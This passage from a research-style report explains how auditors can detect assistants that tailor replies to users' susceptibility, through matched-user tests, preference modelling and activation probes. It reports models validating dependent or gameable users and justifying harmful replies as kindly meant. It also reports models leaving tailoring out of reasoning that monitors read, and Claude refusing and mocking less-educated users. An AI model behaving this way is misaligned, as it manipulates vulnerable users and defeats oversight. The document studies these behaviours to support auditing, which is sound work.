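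In the therapy-talk experiment, a few dozen conversations per round were enough for targeting. Even a tiny fraction of a real assistant's users could supply far more. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so one user in a thousand would have been 500,000 people.

### Reward models with a variable for each user

Meta and Chai each used a shared reward model for all their users. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a shared model serves an average user who may not exist, and that assistants should learn individual preferences. She accepts that learning them creates a risk of psychological manipulation but considers the risk manageable.

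Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, built such a reward model. An ordinary one gives each reply a score, r, and uses the scores to predict which of two replies people will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Poddar and colleagues added z, a list of numbers that stands for the user:

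P(A preferred to B | z) = e^r(A, z) / (e^r(A, z) + e^r(B, z))

The encoder estimates z from a few of the user's past choices, along with how uncertain that estimate is. Another part of the system uses z and a reply to compute the score. Training adjusts both parts to predict the user's choices, with a penalty for moving z far from a standard starting distribution. Nobody specifies what the numbers in z should mean.

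Suppose the dependent user prefers a validating reply to a candid one 80 percent of the time, and the independent user 30 percent of the time. The validating reply's lead in score is then ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the dependent user and ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 for the independent one. An ordinary reward model trained on equal numbers of both would learn a lead of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, which matches neither user. The personalised lead is a form of susceptibility, based on choices between replies instead of thumbs-ups.

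Poddar and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of simulated user, one ranking replies by helpfulness and the other by honesty. With Llama 2 7B, the personalised reward model predicted 76 percent of preferences correctly, compared with 47 percent for an ordinary one. The researchers had filtered out replies on which the users agreed, so an ordinary model could do little better than chance. The benefit would therefore probably be smaller in everyday use. When the researchers plotted z for a version built on GPT-2, the two kinds of user formed separate clusters.

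In that experiment, z effectively recorded which users ranked replies by honesty. An auditor could discover this by holding the conversation and replies fixed, swapping one user's z for another's, and checking which reply scored higher. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 extension of the method, gives z more weight when a user's preferences are clear than when they are uncertain. An auditor could use those weights to find the users whose profiles most affect how replies to them are scored.

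The same design makes a susceptibility model easy to build. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues trained policies that take z as an input and act on it. They also had the system choose the questions that would reveal most about z, which halved the number it needed to ask. An assistant built this way could quickly learn which framing works on a new user, because the method does not distinguish a preference for short answers from a susceptibility to reassurance.

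A developer can't rule out the problem by showing that its system has no such variable. A shared reward model that processes the whole conversation could learn the same differences without storing them in one place, and an assistant trained on its scores could learn them too.

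## Test behaviour with matched users

Training records can show whether an assistant's training encouraged it to treat users differently. An auditor can check whether it does by using matched users, who send the same request and differ in only one cue. The test needs only ordinary access to the assistant, so people outside the company can run it too.

### Building a pair

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant validates dependent users more than others. She writes two conversation histories about the same invented woman, who has spent three months planning to leave her job and open a café. In one, the woman mentions that she no longer decides anything without asking the assistant, and in the other, that she usually talks decisions over with her sister. For the second version, the auditor can draw on a rubric in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which describes people without worrying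 dependence as using an assistant as one resource among many, talking about it casually and managing without it.

Both histories end with the same business plan, which has two serious weaknesses, and the same question about whether to go ahead. *SyPS* (2026) similarly keeps a user's situation fixed while varying cues such as confidence, hedging and emotional pressure. In one variant, the user seeks validation. That would be a poor cue here, because an assistant can give people what they openly ask for without inferring anything about them.

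The assistant answers each version ten times, because its replies vary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, because doing so can change the behaviour under study. A separate language model, the judge, then labels each reply as candid or validating. The judge receives the request and the reply but not the history, so it can't hold replies to dependent users to a different standard. Before the judge sees the replies, the auditor removes phrases that would reveal the cue, such as "I know how much you rely on me".

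She repeats this with 175 different requests. The results below are invented.

| Request | Validating replies, dependent history | Validating replies, independent history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café plan | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | +30 points |
| Quarrel with a neighbour | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | −10 points |
| Draft of a short story | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 points |
| All 175 requests | 770 of 1,750 (44%) | 665 of 1,750 (38%) | +6 points |

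### How many pairs a 5-point difference takes

The number of pairs depends on how much the differences in the last column vary. Part of that variation is real, because a cue may matter more for a business plan than for a short story. The rest comes from the randomness of the replies, which shrinks as the auditor samples more of them:

V = variance of the true differences + 2w / K

Here V is the variance of the measured differences, K is the number of replies to each user, and w is the average variance of a single reply, where a validating reply counts as 1 and a candid one as 0. If requests range evenly from those the assistant never validates to those it always validates, w is 1/6, as in an example Miller works through. Suppose the true differences have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, or a variance of 0.0225. With ten replies to each user, V is 0.0225 + 0.0333 = 0.056.

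The number of pairs needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 5-point difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / 0.05² ≈ 175

| Replies to each user | Pairs needed | Total replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,120 | 2,240 |
| 10 | about 175 | 3,500 |
| 50 | about 90 | 9,000 |

Good histories take more work to produce than replies, so ten replies to each user is a reasonable compromise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in models' answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions, which is why repeated sampling helps so much. Pairing also helps, because the auditor would have needed about 630 requests in each group if the dependent and independent users had sent different requests.

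In the invented results, the standard error is √(0.056/175), or 1.8 points, so the 95 percent interval for the 6-point difference runs from 2.5 to 9.5. If the measured difference had been 0.5 points, the interval would have run from −3 to +4, which would rule out an average difference of 5 points but not one of 3. The auditor should decide in advance how small a difference would count as no targeting.

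The 175 requests must also each describe a different situation. Thirty-five situations in five wordings each would provide much less information, because rewordings of one request tend to get similar replies. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error.

### Controls

A history can change an assistant's replies simply by being long or personal. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta gave 14 models messages in which invented users made doubtful claims, and counted how often the models agreed when they should have objected. Putting the user's own profile before the message raised this rate by 7 points. Another person's profile barely changed it, and a long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points, so the profile's effect didn't come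 from extra text alone.

A long personal conversation, however, raised wrongful agreement by about 2 points even when the conversation came from a different invented user. So comparing a dependent user's history with no history would confuse the effect of dependence with the effect of chatting about one's life. In the café example, the two histories are equally long and personal.

The effect also depended on how far the profile was from the message. It fell from 7 points to 4 when 32,000 tokens of technical conversation separated the two. A test that always puts the cue just before the request could therefore overstate the effect on a user who mentioned her loneliness weeks ago.

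The auditor also needs several wordings of each cue, because with only one she would not know whether she had measured a reaction to dependence or to a particular sentence. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models made different hiring decisions about otherwise identical applicants when gender was signalled by pronouns, first names or job descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women by 2.8 to 5.1 points in the versions that the paper reported as unmentioned biases.

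Then there is the judge, whose mistakes shrink real differences even when it makes them equally often for both users. If it recognises 90 percent of validating replies but also mislabels 10 percent of candid ones as validating, a true 5-point difference appears as:

5 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 4 points

People should therefore label a sample of replies independently, without knowing which history produced them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that their judge agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 92 percent of 299 replies. Checking for the judge's most likely mistake also helps. Zhang and colleagues wanted to count replies that cleared a user of blame, which a judge could confuse with replies that were merely kind. Their judges made this mistake on only seven of 52 warm replies that also named the user's fault.

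*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) runs its test on cases where the right answer is known, which suggests two more checks for the matched-user test. The auditor could compare two batches of replies to the same history, which should show no difference. She could then test an assistant she has instructed to reassure dependent users. If the test misses this behaviour, a null result on the real assistant is weak evidence that it treats matched users alike.

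### What tests of released assistants found

In matched tests, released models have treated users differently. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They put short user biographies in front of the questions, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin, and compared the answers with those given without a biography.

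On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English. The user's country had a less consistent effect. Among highly educated users, Claude did significantly worse for those from Iran, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences between countries. Claude also refused to answer less educated, non-native speakers almost 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography. When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in 44 percent of Claude's responses to less educated users.

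This is good evidence that the models reacted to traits, but it doesn't show that they reacted to susceptibility. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human raters with less expertise may have rewarded answers that confirmed their mistakes, which could explain some of the lost accuracy. It doesn't explain the mockery well, since few users would approve of a parody of their English. The biographies were also somewhat caricatured, which may have enlarged the effects. The study was published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, but its models date from 2024.

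Newer models still react to who the user is. In a 2026 study of what they call user awareness, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 identities through the coding tool Claude Code, which can show the model a user's e-mail address. They included 70 well-known AI figures and matched each with an unfamiliar name at the same employer, to separate the effect of the person from that of the workplace. They also included 70 ordinary Americans to measure how much results vary between unremarkable names.

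Claude's behaviour shifted most when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. After saying what it would do in an ethical dilemma, Claude was 5 points less confident that it would actually do it, a drop nearly eight times the standard deviation among ordinary users. It was also 7 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. In a smaller comparison of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence to her than to ordinary users, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

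These models were reacting to an identity, and perhaps to the traits they associate with it. Zhong and colleagues did not measure which answers Askell would approve of, so the results provide no evidence about susceptibility. They do make audits that use only invented people harder to trust, since a model may behave differently with someone it recognises.

The Meta experiment has the result closest to susceptibility. Its messages also varied in how open the user seemed to disagreement, which is a cue to how someone will take a candid reply. Without any profile, the 14 models wrongly agreed, on average, with 34 percent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14 percent from users who seemed open to it. But the messages were not matched pairs, so other differences in wording may have contributed. A simple tendency to agree with people who sound unwilling to hear objections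 would also produce this result.

The user's own profile raised wrongful agreement by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini and by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus, so results from one assistant are a poor guide to another.

### Estimating a policy from real conversations

Studies of real conversations avoid caricatured users, but the users are not matched. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 messages from conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

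They first used a language model to sort each user message into one of five states, such as distress or asking for help, and each reply into one of seven types, such as advice, a follow-up question or pushback. They then estimated how likely each state was to come next, given the current state and the type of reply. Finally, they used an algorithm to search for rewards that would lead a chatbot to behave as the real one did, assuming it usually, but not always, picks the reply with the higher reward. The result is an estimated policy, which gives the probability of each type of reply in each state.

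When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 was 30 points more likely than Replika to offer practical support. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. It also asked fewer questions of people who scored high on depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Replika gave more advice to people who had a strong bond with it. Chu and colleagues call these comparisons between types of user exploratory.

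Such differences show, at most, that the chatbot reacts to users' traits. A lonely person and a contented one may both write messages labelled "distress" but say very different things, and either the loneliness or what they wrote could explain the replies. The estimated reward only summarises how the chatbot behaved and doesn't show what the developer rewarded in training. The language model that labelled the replies also found only about a third of those that human labellers classed as pushback, boundaries or referrals, so real differences in pushback could look much smaller than they are.

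Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, show how easily an assistant's response to a topic could be mistaken for a reaction to the user. They simulated everyday conversations between five models and users with 15 response styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts. The models used largely the same mix of persuasive techniques across styles, though they gave more encouragement to users who vented. Topic made a much larger difference. Encouragement appeared in 53 percent of replies about mental health, compared with 20 percent overall. If dependent users raise mental health more often, an unmatched comparison would show them getting more encouragement even from an assistant that ignores dependence.

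*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and finds signs of sycophancy in more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages. Here too, there were no matched users, so we cannot tell whether the chatbots treated these people differently or would have flattered anyone.

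### Inferring a stored profile from choices

An assistant with memory may hold a profile of the user that an auditor can't access. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to infer the profile's contents from the assistant's choices. The paper presents the method as a privacy attack by an outsider who interacts with someone's assistant, but an auditor could use the same steps.

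Suppose the outsider asks for a restaurant recommendation without mentioning diet, and the assistant suggests only vegetarian places. The outsider hypothesises that the profile marks the user as vegetarian, repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs, then tries another task, such as ordering catering. A vegetarian menu supports the hypothesis, while a meat-heavy one counts against it. The outsider keeps only hypotheses that have enough support and no contradiction. In benchmark tests, this method scored more than six times as high as the best competing attack at recovering the hidden information.

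It recovers preferences and constraints, which are closer to traits than to susceptibility. An auditor could adapt it by testing the hypothesis "this user needs reassurance" on a business plan, a medical question and a poem. Consistent reassurance would suggest that the assistant carries something about the user from task to task, but would not show whether the profile records her dependence, her past reactions or an instruction to be gentle.

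A model's use of a framing does not show that the framing works. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people and found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Even if labels on replies show that dependent users get more validation, evaluators need data on those users' reactions to learn whether the validation wins their approval.

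### Why ordinary benchmarks miss targeting

A standard benchmark gives a model a fixed list of questions, usually without a user history, and averages the scores. It can miss targeting because the cue that triggers the behaviour never appears. When Williams and colleagues trained a model on a user population in which 2 percent were gameable, its scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks were indistinguishable from those of the starting model. But its replies to two nearly identical users, one gullible and one independent, were clearly different.

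Even a benchmark that included the cue could dilute the effect. If 2 percent of its users seemed dependent and the model gave harmful replies to 80 percent of them, the overall rate of harmful replies would rise by only 1.6 percentage points. Williams and colleagues found that mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the model's benchmark results but hardly reduced its harmful replies in the therapy environment.

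Zhang and colleagues' models became more willing to clear all users of blame, so tests did not need a particular user cue to elicit the change, but standard tests still failed to detect it. Endorsement of users who were at fault rose by 6 to 25 points. The models trained from Qwen stayed within about 4 points of their starting scores on a sycophancy benchmark, and their scores on an empathy test were unrelated to the share of validation-seekers in training. Scores on a third test, of emotional validation, did not rise either. That test measured warmth, and for models in the Qwen family it classed as validating 73 to 92 percent of the warm replies that also pointed out the user's fault.

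A matched test could also miss such a shift, because it measures only the difference between two users. The auditor should run it on the versions from before and after approval training. If the earlier version had validated both users in the café test 30 percent of the time, the later rates of 44 percent for the dependent user and 38 percent for the other would mean a rise of 8 points for everyone and another 6 for dependent users.

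The harder limitation is that an auditor can test only the cues she thinks of. In the favourite-colour experiment described earlier, the model targeted users who liked red, a cue few auditors would have tried. Arcuschin and colleagues automate part of the search by having a language model propose cues from a few sample inputs, then testing each cue on hundreds or thousands more. Testing more cues raises the chance of a false alarm, so each cue needs stronger evidence. With a standard correction, testing 20 cues would require about 330 pairs per cue instead of 175. A developer can also sample users from the training data, where any cue the model learned must have appeared.

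### Reading the model's reasoning and asking it directly

The reasoning that many models write before they reply may not show an auditor why a dependent user got a different answer. Williams and colleagues compared a trained model's reasoning for gameable and non-gameable copies of the same user. The model almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading her situation, and only rarely stated a harmful motive. The researchers had trained the model only on its replies, but this was enough to distort its reasoning too.

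Kind-sounding reasoning therefore doesn't prove that a reply is safe. The stated reason may have played no part in producing the reply, so it is only weak evidence of motives, good or bad. The reasoning sometimes expressed a willingness to deceive users for the users' own benefit. An auditor who finds such a passage should test whether replies change as it implies.

The absence of any mention of tailoring in a model's reasoning is even less informative. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models cues about a user's preferences, such as political leanings or expertise. One judge read only the reasoning, to see whether it recorded a decision to tailor the answer, and another read only the answer. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, such as a search through the user's e-mails, than when it came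 in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. A memory system could deliver stored information about a user in much the same way.

Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. Gema and colleagues also had a language model look for tailoring in the transcripts. Using the answers and their context, it ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one a little over 70 percent of the time. Access to the reasoning improved this by at most 2 points.

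Other experiments also found that a model's reasoning often omits what changed its answer. When one sentence about an applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan, its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12 percent of cases. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when models reached opposite conclusions on the same question, their reasoning was usually almost as similar as when they agreed, though GPT-4o was an exception. In the user-awareness study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned the user in under 2 percent of their reasoning, although the user's identity significantly changed their answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash mentioned the user in 63 percent, so reasoning is more useful for auditing some models than others.

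The auditor can also ask the assistant what it knows about the user. When Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a user's name and profession and asked what it knew about them, it recalled specific achievements for 61 to 71 percent of famous users. Such answers show that the model has the information, but not that the information affects its other replies. A denial is also weak evidence, and the auditor can check it against the matched test.

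A model's admission that it tailors its replies also needs checking. When Williams and colleagues confronted their trained model about its tailored replies, it tended either to end the conversation or to admit the tailoring. The admission was true, but a model trained to please might agree with any accusation. An auditor could test for this by putting the same accusation to a model that treats matched users alike. If that model admits to tailoring just as often, the admissions are not evidence of tailoring.

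## Read the user model with probes, and check the text floor

A matched-user test can show that an assistant treats two users differently, but not what the assistant represents about either of them. To find that out, an auditor has to examine the model's activations, usually with a linear probe. This requires the developer's cooperation or public weights.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a model represents users' dependence on it. She collects 1,000 conversations, half with dependent users and half with independent ones, and runs each through the model up to the point where the assistant would reply. She records the activations at one layer and one token, usually the last token because only its activations can draw on the whole conversation. For each conversation, these activations form a list of numbers, h, which has 2,880 entries in OpenAI's open-weight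 GPT-OSS 20B.

The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

P(dependent | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here w is the list of weights and b is the constant. If h had only three numbers, 0.8, −0.2 and 1.5, with weights of 1.0, 2.0 and 0.6 and a constant of −0.5, the total would be 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.8. The probe's estimate of the probability that the user is dependent would then be 0.69.

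The auditor trains the probe with logistic regression, which finds the weights and constant that make the known labels most probable. The language model doesn't change. With thousands of weights and only hundreds of conversations, a probe can fit its training data by luck, so she penalises large weights and tests the probe on held-back conversations. She repeats this at every layer and picks the best layer using data that she leaves out of the final test.

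She can report the probe's accuracy or its AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random dependent user above a random independent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Reading demographics

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B, a Meta model that is now several generations old. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with given attributes, which produced 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per attribute. The probes were 94 to 98 percent accurate after the researchers added a prompt asking the model about the user, and 91 to 96 percent accurate without it, at the end of the user's own message. The scores without the prompt matter more to an auditor, because asking a model about a user may lead it to infer something it otherwise wouldn't.

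In *What Kind of User Are You?*, the group (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) then extended the work to several open-weight chatbots and also tried their probes on Reddit comments by real people who had stated their gender. Probes trained only on synthetic users identified it correctly 89.5 percent of the time. That is a harder test than more synthetic conversations, but Reddit comments aren't messages to an assistant, and a classifier that sees only the words might do well too. Chen and colleagues caution that confounding variables make such analysis delicate. They had already dropped a non-binary category, partly because the synthetic conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

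A probe's success is more informative when the test users reveal an attribute differently from the training users. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes on 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which users of four models stated their gender, race and class outright. Each dialogue also mentioned someone with different attributes, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so a probe could not succeed just by detecting the word "rich". On held-out dialogues, the AUC was above 0.98 for the three larger models and above 0.92 for the smallest.

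They then applied the same probes to users who revealed only a name, a job or a preference. In Magistral, a French model with 24 billion parameters, the probes distinguished typically male from typically female first names with an AUC of 0.989, and surnames common among Black Americans from those common among White Americans with an AUC of 0.984. For 50 occupations, the gender the probes predicted followed the actual share of women in the job, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. The class they predicted followed wages less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70.

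Wording alone can hardly explain the results for names. A classifier that only counted words in sentences like "I'm a woman" would learn nothing about the name Connor, so the association between Connor and men must come from the language model's own training. But the model might register "male" whenever a male name appears, whoever it belongs to. The researchers checked that their probes could distinguish the user from other people when the text stated or implied their attributes. A similar check for names would have the user mention a brother called Connor.

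Their test prompts were also synthetic, so success on indirect cues may not carry over to ordinary chat. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on explicit cues scored at least 0.98 on similar data but only about 0.4 on natural conversations.

### Probes for persuasion

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, came closer to probing for susceptibility. They trained probes to detect whether a persuasion attempt succeeds, whether the persuader is appealing to logic, to emotion or to credibility, and five personality traits of the person being persuaded. They trained the probes on Llama-3.2-3B's activations as it processed dialogues written by GPT-4o, about 100 for each class. They then tested the probes on dialogues between GPT-based agents and on human conversations in which one person asked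 another to donate to charity.

The probe for success worked well. On the synthetic dialogues, it separated successes from failures perfectly by the second-to-last turn. On the human conversations, it did best around the middle, when people tend to say whether they will donate. In one failed attempt, its estimate fell sharply when the person explained that they chose their own charities, then rose again at "Have a nice day!", apparently because the probe scored a cheerful goodbye as agreement.

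The other probes gave less clear results. For personality, neither the probes nor two language models asked directly did best on every trait. The strategy labels were uncertain because GPT-4 and a human annotator often disagreed about which strategy a message used (agreement was 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

These probes did not find a susceptibility model. Llama-3.2-3B only processed finished transcripts, so its activations could not have affected what the persuader wrote. Most of the data were synthetic, and a language model playing an agreeable or anxious person may follow a stereotype. The probe for success also worked best once people had made their decision clear, whereas an assistant choosing a framing would have to predict the reaction beforehand. And each conversation had only one outcome, so we can't tell how the same person would have reacted to a different approach.

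In both datasets, emotional appeals were more common with people the probes scored as extraverted. Jaipersaud and colleagues cautiously suggest that extraverts may be more susceptible to such appeals. But the correlation doesn't measure whether the appeals worked, and persuaders may simply talk more emotionally to outgoing people.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (October 2026) argued that a probe score has no fixed meaning, because simple features of the text may account for part of it. He proposes comparing each score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well a chosen set of simple inputs predicts the property, and the ceiling is how well the full input could predict it. He calls the gap between them the headroom. A score at or below the floor is not, by itself, evidence that the model adds anything to the simple inputs.

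For a numerical property T, the floor is:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

O stands for the simple inputs. The fraction is the share of the variation in T that remains once O is known, so the floor is the share that the best possible prediction from O would explain. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O. For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead. He then calculates how much of the headroom the probe recovers:

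U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A U of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple inputs, and a U of 1 means it recovers everything the full input could reveal.

If the simple inputs come from the wording, this floor is the text floor. To estimate it, researchers can train the same kind of classifier as the probe on word counts instead of activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the usual method, which turns each text into a list with one number per word and gives rare words more weight. Garg counted single words, pairs of adjacent words and sequences of two to four characters. This classifier contains no language model and learns only from the probe's own training conversations.

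For the 2024 demographic probes, the text floor did about as well as the activations. The table gives accuracies, with the floor's 95 percent interval in brackets.

| Attribute | Guessing the most common class | Text floor | Probe after a question about the user | Probe at the end of the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
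| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Take gender, where the probe had its largest lead. Garg could not estimate the ceiling, so he set it to 1, the highest possible value:

U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

Without rounding, Garg gets a U of 0.27, which would mean the probe recovers about a quarter of what the word counts miss. But the headroom is so small that tiny errors change U a lot. U would be 0.45 with the floor at 0.89, the bottom of its interval, and 0 with the floor at 0.94, the top. Garg therefore relies on the direct comparison, in which every probe that followed a question about the user scores within the floor's interval. The probes at the end of the user's message, which are closer to normal use, all score below the floor.

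The cues were in what the simulated users wrote, since the floor was still 0.91 to 0.98 when the classifier saw only their messages. Garg also trained the word-count classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat. Accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.90 for socioeconomic status and 0.76 for gender. He concludes that part of the cue was the style of the model that wrote the conversations. But the drop for gender is probably because Llama-2-Chat's conversations contained fewer signs of gender, as a classifier both trained and tested on them reached only 0.77.

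Garg cautions that the published accuracies cannot establish whether the model has a user model, because the conversations were written to reveal the attributes.

### When probes beat the floor

Text floors can be lower. Other researchers had trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Probes trained on number comparisons were 97 percent accurate on Spanish–English translations. Garg's word-count classifier, trained and tested on the same statements, was 49 percent accurate, no better than guessing. That makes U equal to (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94. Knowing which words appear in true statements about numbers doesn't help with translations, so the probes must have found something more general.

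Word counts also capture sentiment only partly, because the meaning of phrases such as "not bad" depends on context. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.97 for predicting sentiment from activations and 0.83 from word counts.

The text floor is much higher for sycophancy, a property closer to susceptibility. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that word counts could distinguish sycophantic replies from others with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.08 below the probes. If researchers label users by how eagerly they ask for reassurance, a susceptibility probe could easily end up barely outperforming word counts too.

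The choice of labels also affects what a probe finds. Othello-GPT is a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, in which discs change colour when the opponent traps them. Garg's floor, which used who had placed each disc but ignored later colour changes, was correct for 80 percent of squares. A linear probe for whether a square was black, white or empty was correct for only 74 percent. When the labels were changed to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, a linear probe reached 99 percent and the floor 81. Similarly, an auditor who finds no sign of "dependent" in a model might still find "prefers validation to candour".

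### High floors and low scores are both ambiguous

A model can represent only what the conversation or its training reveals about a user, so it will often have to rely on wording. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for e-mails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One style used more hedges, tag questions and words such as "lovely", which earlier research associates with women. Four language models tended to use plainer language when answering requests in this style, while signing a request with a man's or a woman's name had no consistent effect. A word counter would easily detect the difference in style, but that difference still changed what the user received. The models may have inferred the user's gender or reacted only to the style, and a high text floor can't show which.

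The headroom between the text floor and the ceiling can disappear in two ways, and both could affect probes for susceptibility. If almost every dependent user likes validation, signs of dependence in the wording will predict approval nearly as well as anything could. The floor then rises to the ceiling, and even a high probe score is weak evidence of a user model. The ceiling can also fall to the floor if nothing in the conversation indicates how the user would take criticism. In that case a low probe score is weak evidence against a user model, because no model could have done better.

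Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, measured how quickly scores fall when cues are rare. A gender probe had an AUC of about 1.0 when every sentence contained an explicit marker such as "he" or "she", and 0.70 when about seven in ten contained none. They also derive the best AUC that any probe could achieve. If a cue is unmistakable whenever it appears, and a share α of the texts contain one, their formula reduces to:

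best AUC = 1 − (1 − α)² / 2

No probe can score above 0.76 when 30 percent of conversations contain cues, or above 0.60 when 10 percent do. A model may therefore represent the property very clearly whenever a cue appears, even if the probe's score on ordinary conversations is modest.

Small samples make low scores even harder to interpret. In a sample of 100 sentences with sparser markers, Hai and Li got an AUC of 0.55. The standard error for a probe that has learned nothing is 0.058 with 50 test users of each type, so 0.55 could easily be luck. With 500 of each, it would be 0.018, and the same score would be clear evidence that the probe beats chance.

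### Rules for a susceptibility probe

The labels for a susceptibility probe should come from users' measured reactions to different framings. If the auditor instead asks a language model to play users who crave reassurance, the simulated users will write like people who crave reassurance, and word counts will identify them. She needs users who write alike but react differently. The dependent user and the woman who is tired of reassurance would qualify only if the woman had not said in the conversation that she was tired of it.

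The auditor should also hold out whole phrasings and topics, not just individual conversations. If "I couldn't decide this without you" appears in both the training and test data, the probe may just learn the sentence. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) guards against this in a study of whether language models can tell human from AI-written German texts. Laubrock put all texts derived from the same original in either the training or the test data, never both. He also repeated the procedure with shuffled labels, and the probes fell to chance, as they should. When he applied a probe trained on newspaper articles to chat messages, it tended to label human messages as AI-written and AI messages as human. A susceptibility probe trained on business plans could fail in the same way on medical questions.

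She should then train a text baseline on exactly the same data. On the chat messages, Laubrock found that word frequencies separated human from AI texts better than the typical probe did (a d′ of 1.73 against 1.35). But a probe could match the text baseline while relying on different information. To check, she can train a classifier on the word counts and activations together:

gain = score(word counts + activations) − score(word counts)

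For Othello-GPT, Garg replaced word counts with the record of who placed each disc. The gain was −0.001 for the labels "black" and "white" and 0.18 for "mine" and "theirs".

An untrained copy of the model, with random weights, is another baseline. Its activations still mix all the words of the conversation, and Garg cites earlier studies in which probes on such random networks reached high accuracy. If a susceptibility probe does just as well on the untrained copy, the score is no evidence that the model learned anything about users.

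Finally, the auditor should compare the model before and after training on approval. These invented results are for a probe that measures whether a user prefers validation to candour, and the maximum possible value is 1.

| What the classifier receives | AUC | U |
|---|---|---|
| Word and letter counts | 0.70 | 0 |
| Activations of an untrained copy | 0.66 | −0.13 |
| Activations before approval training | 0.73 | 0.10 |
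| Activations after approval training | 0.85 | 0.50 |

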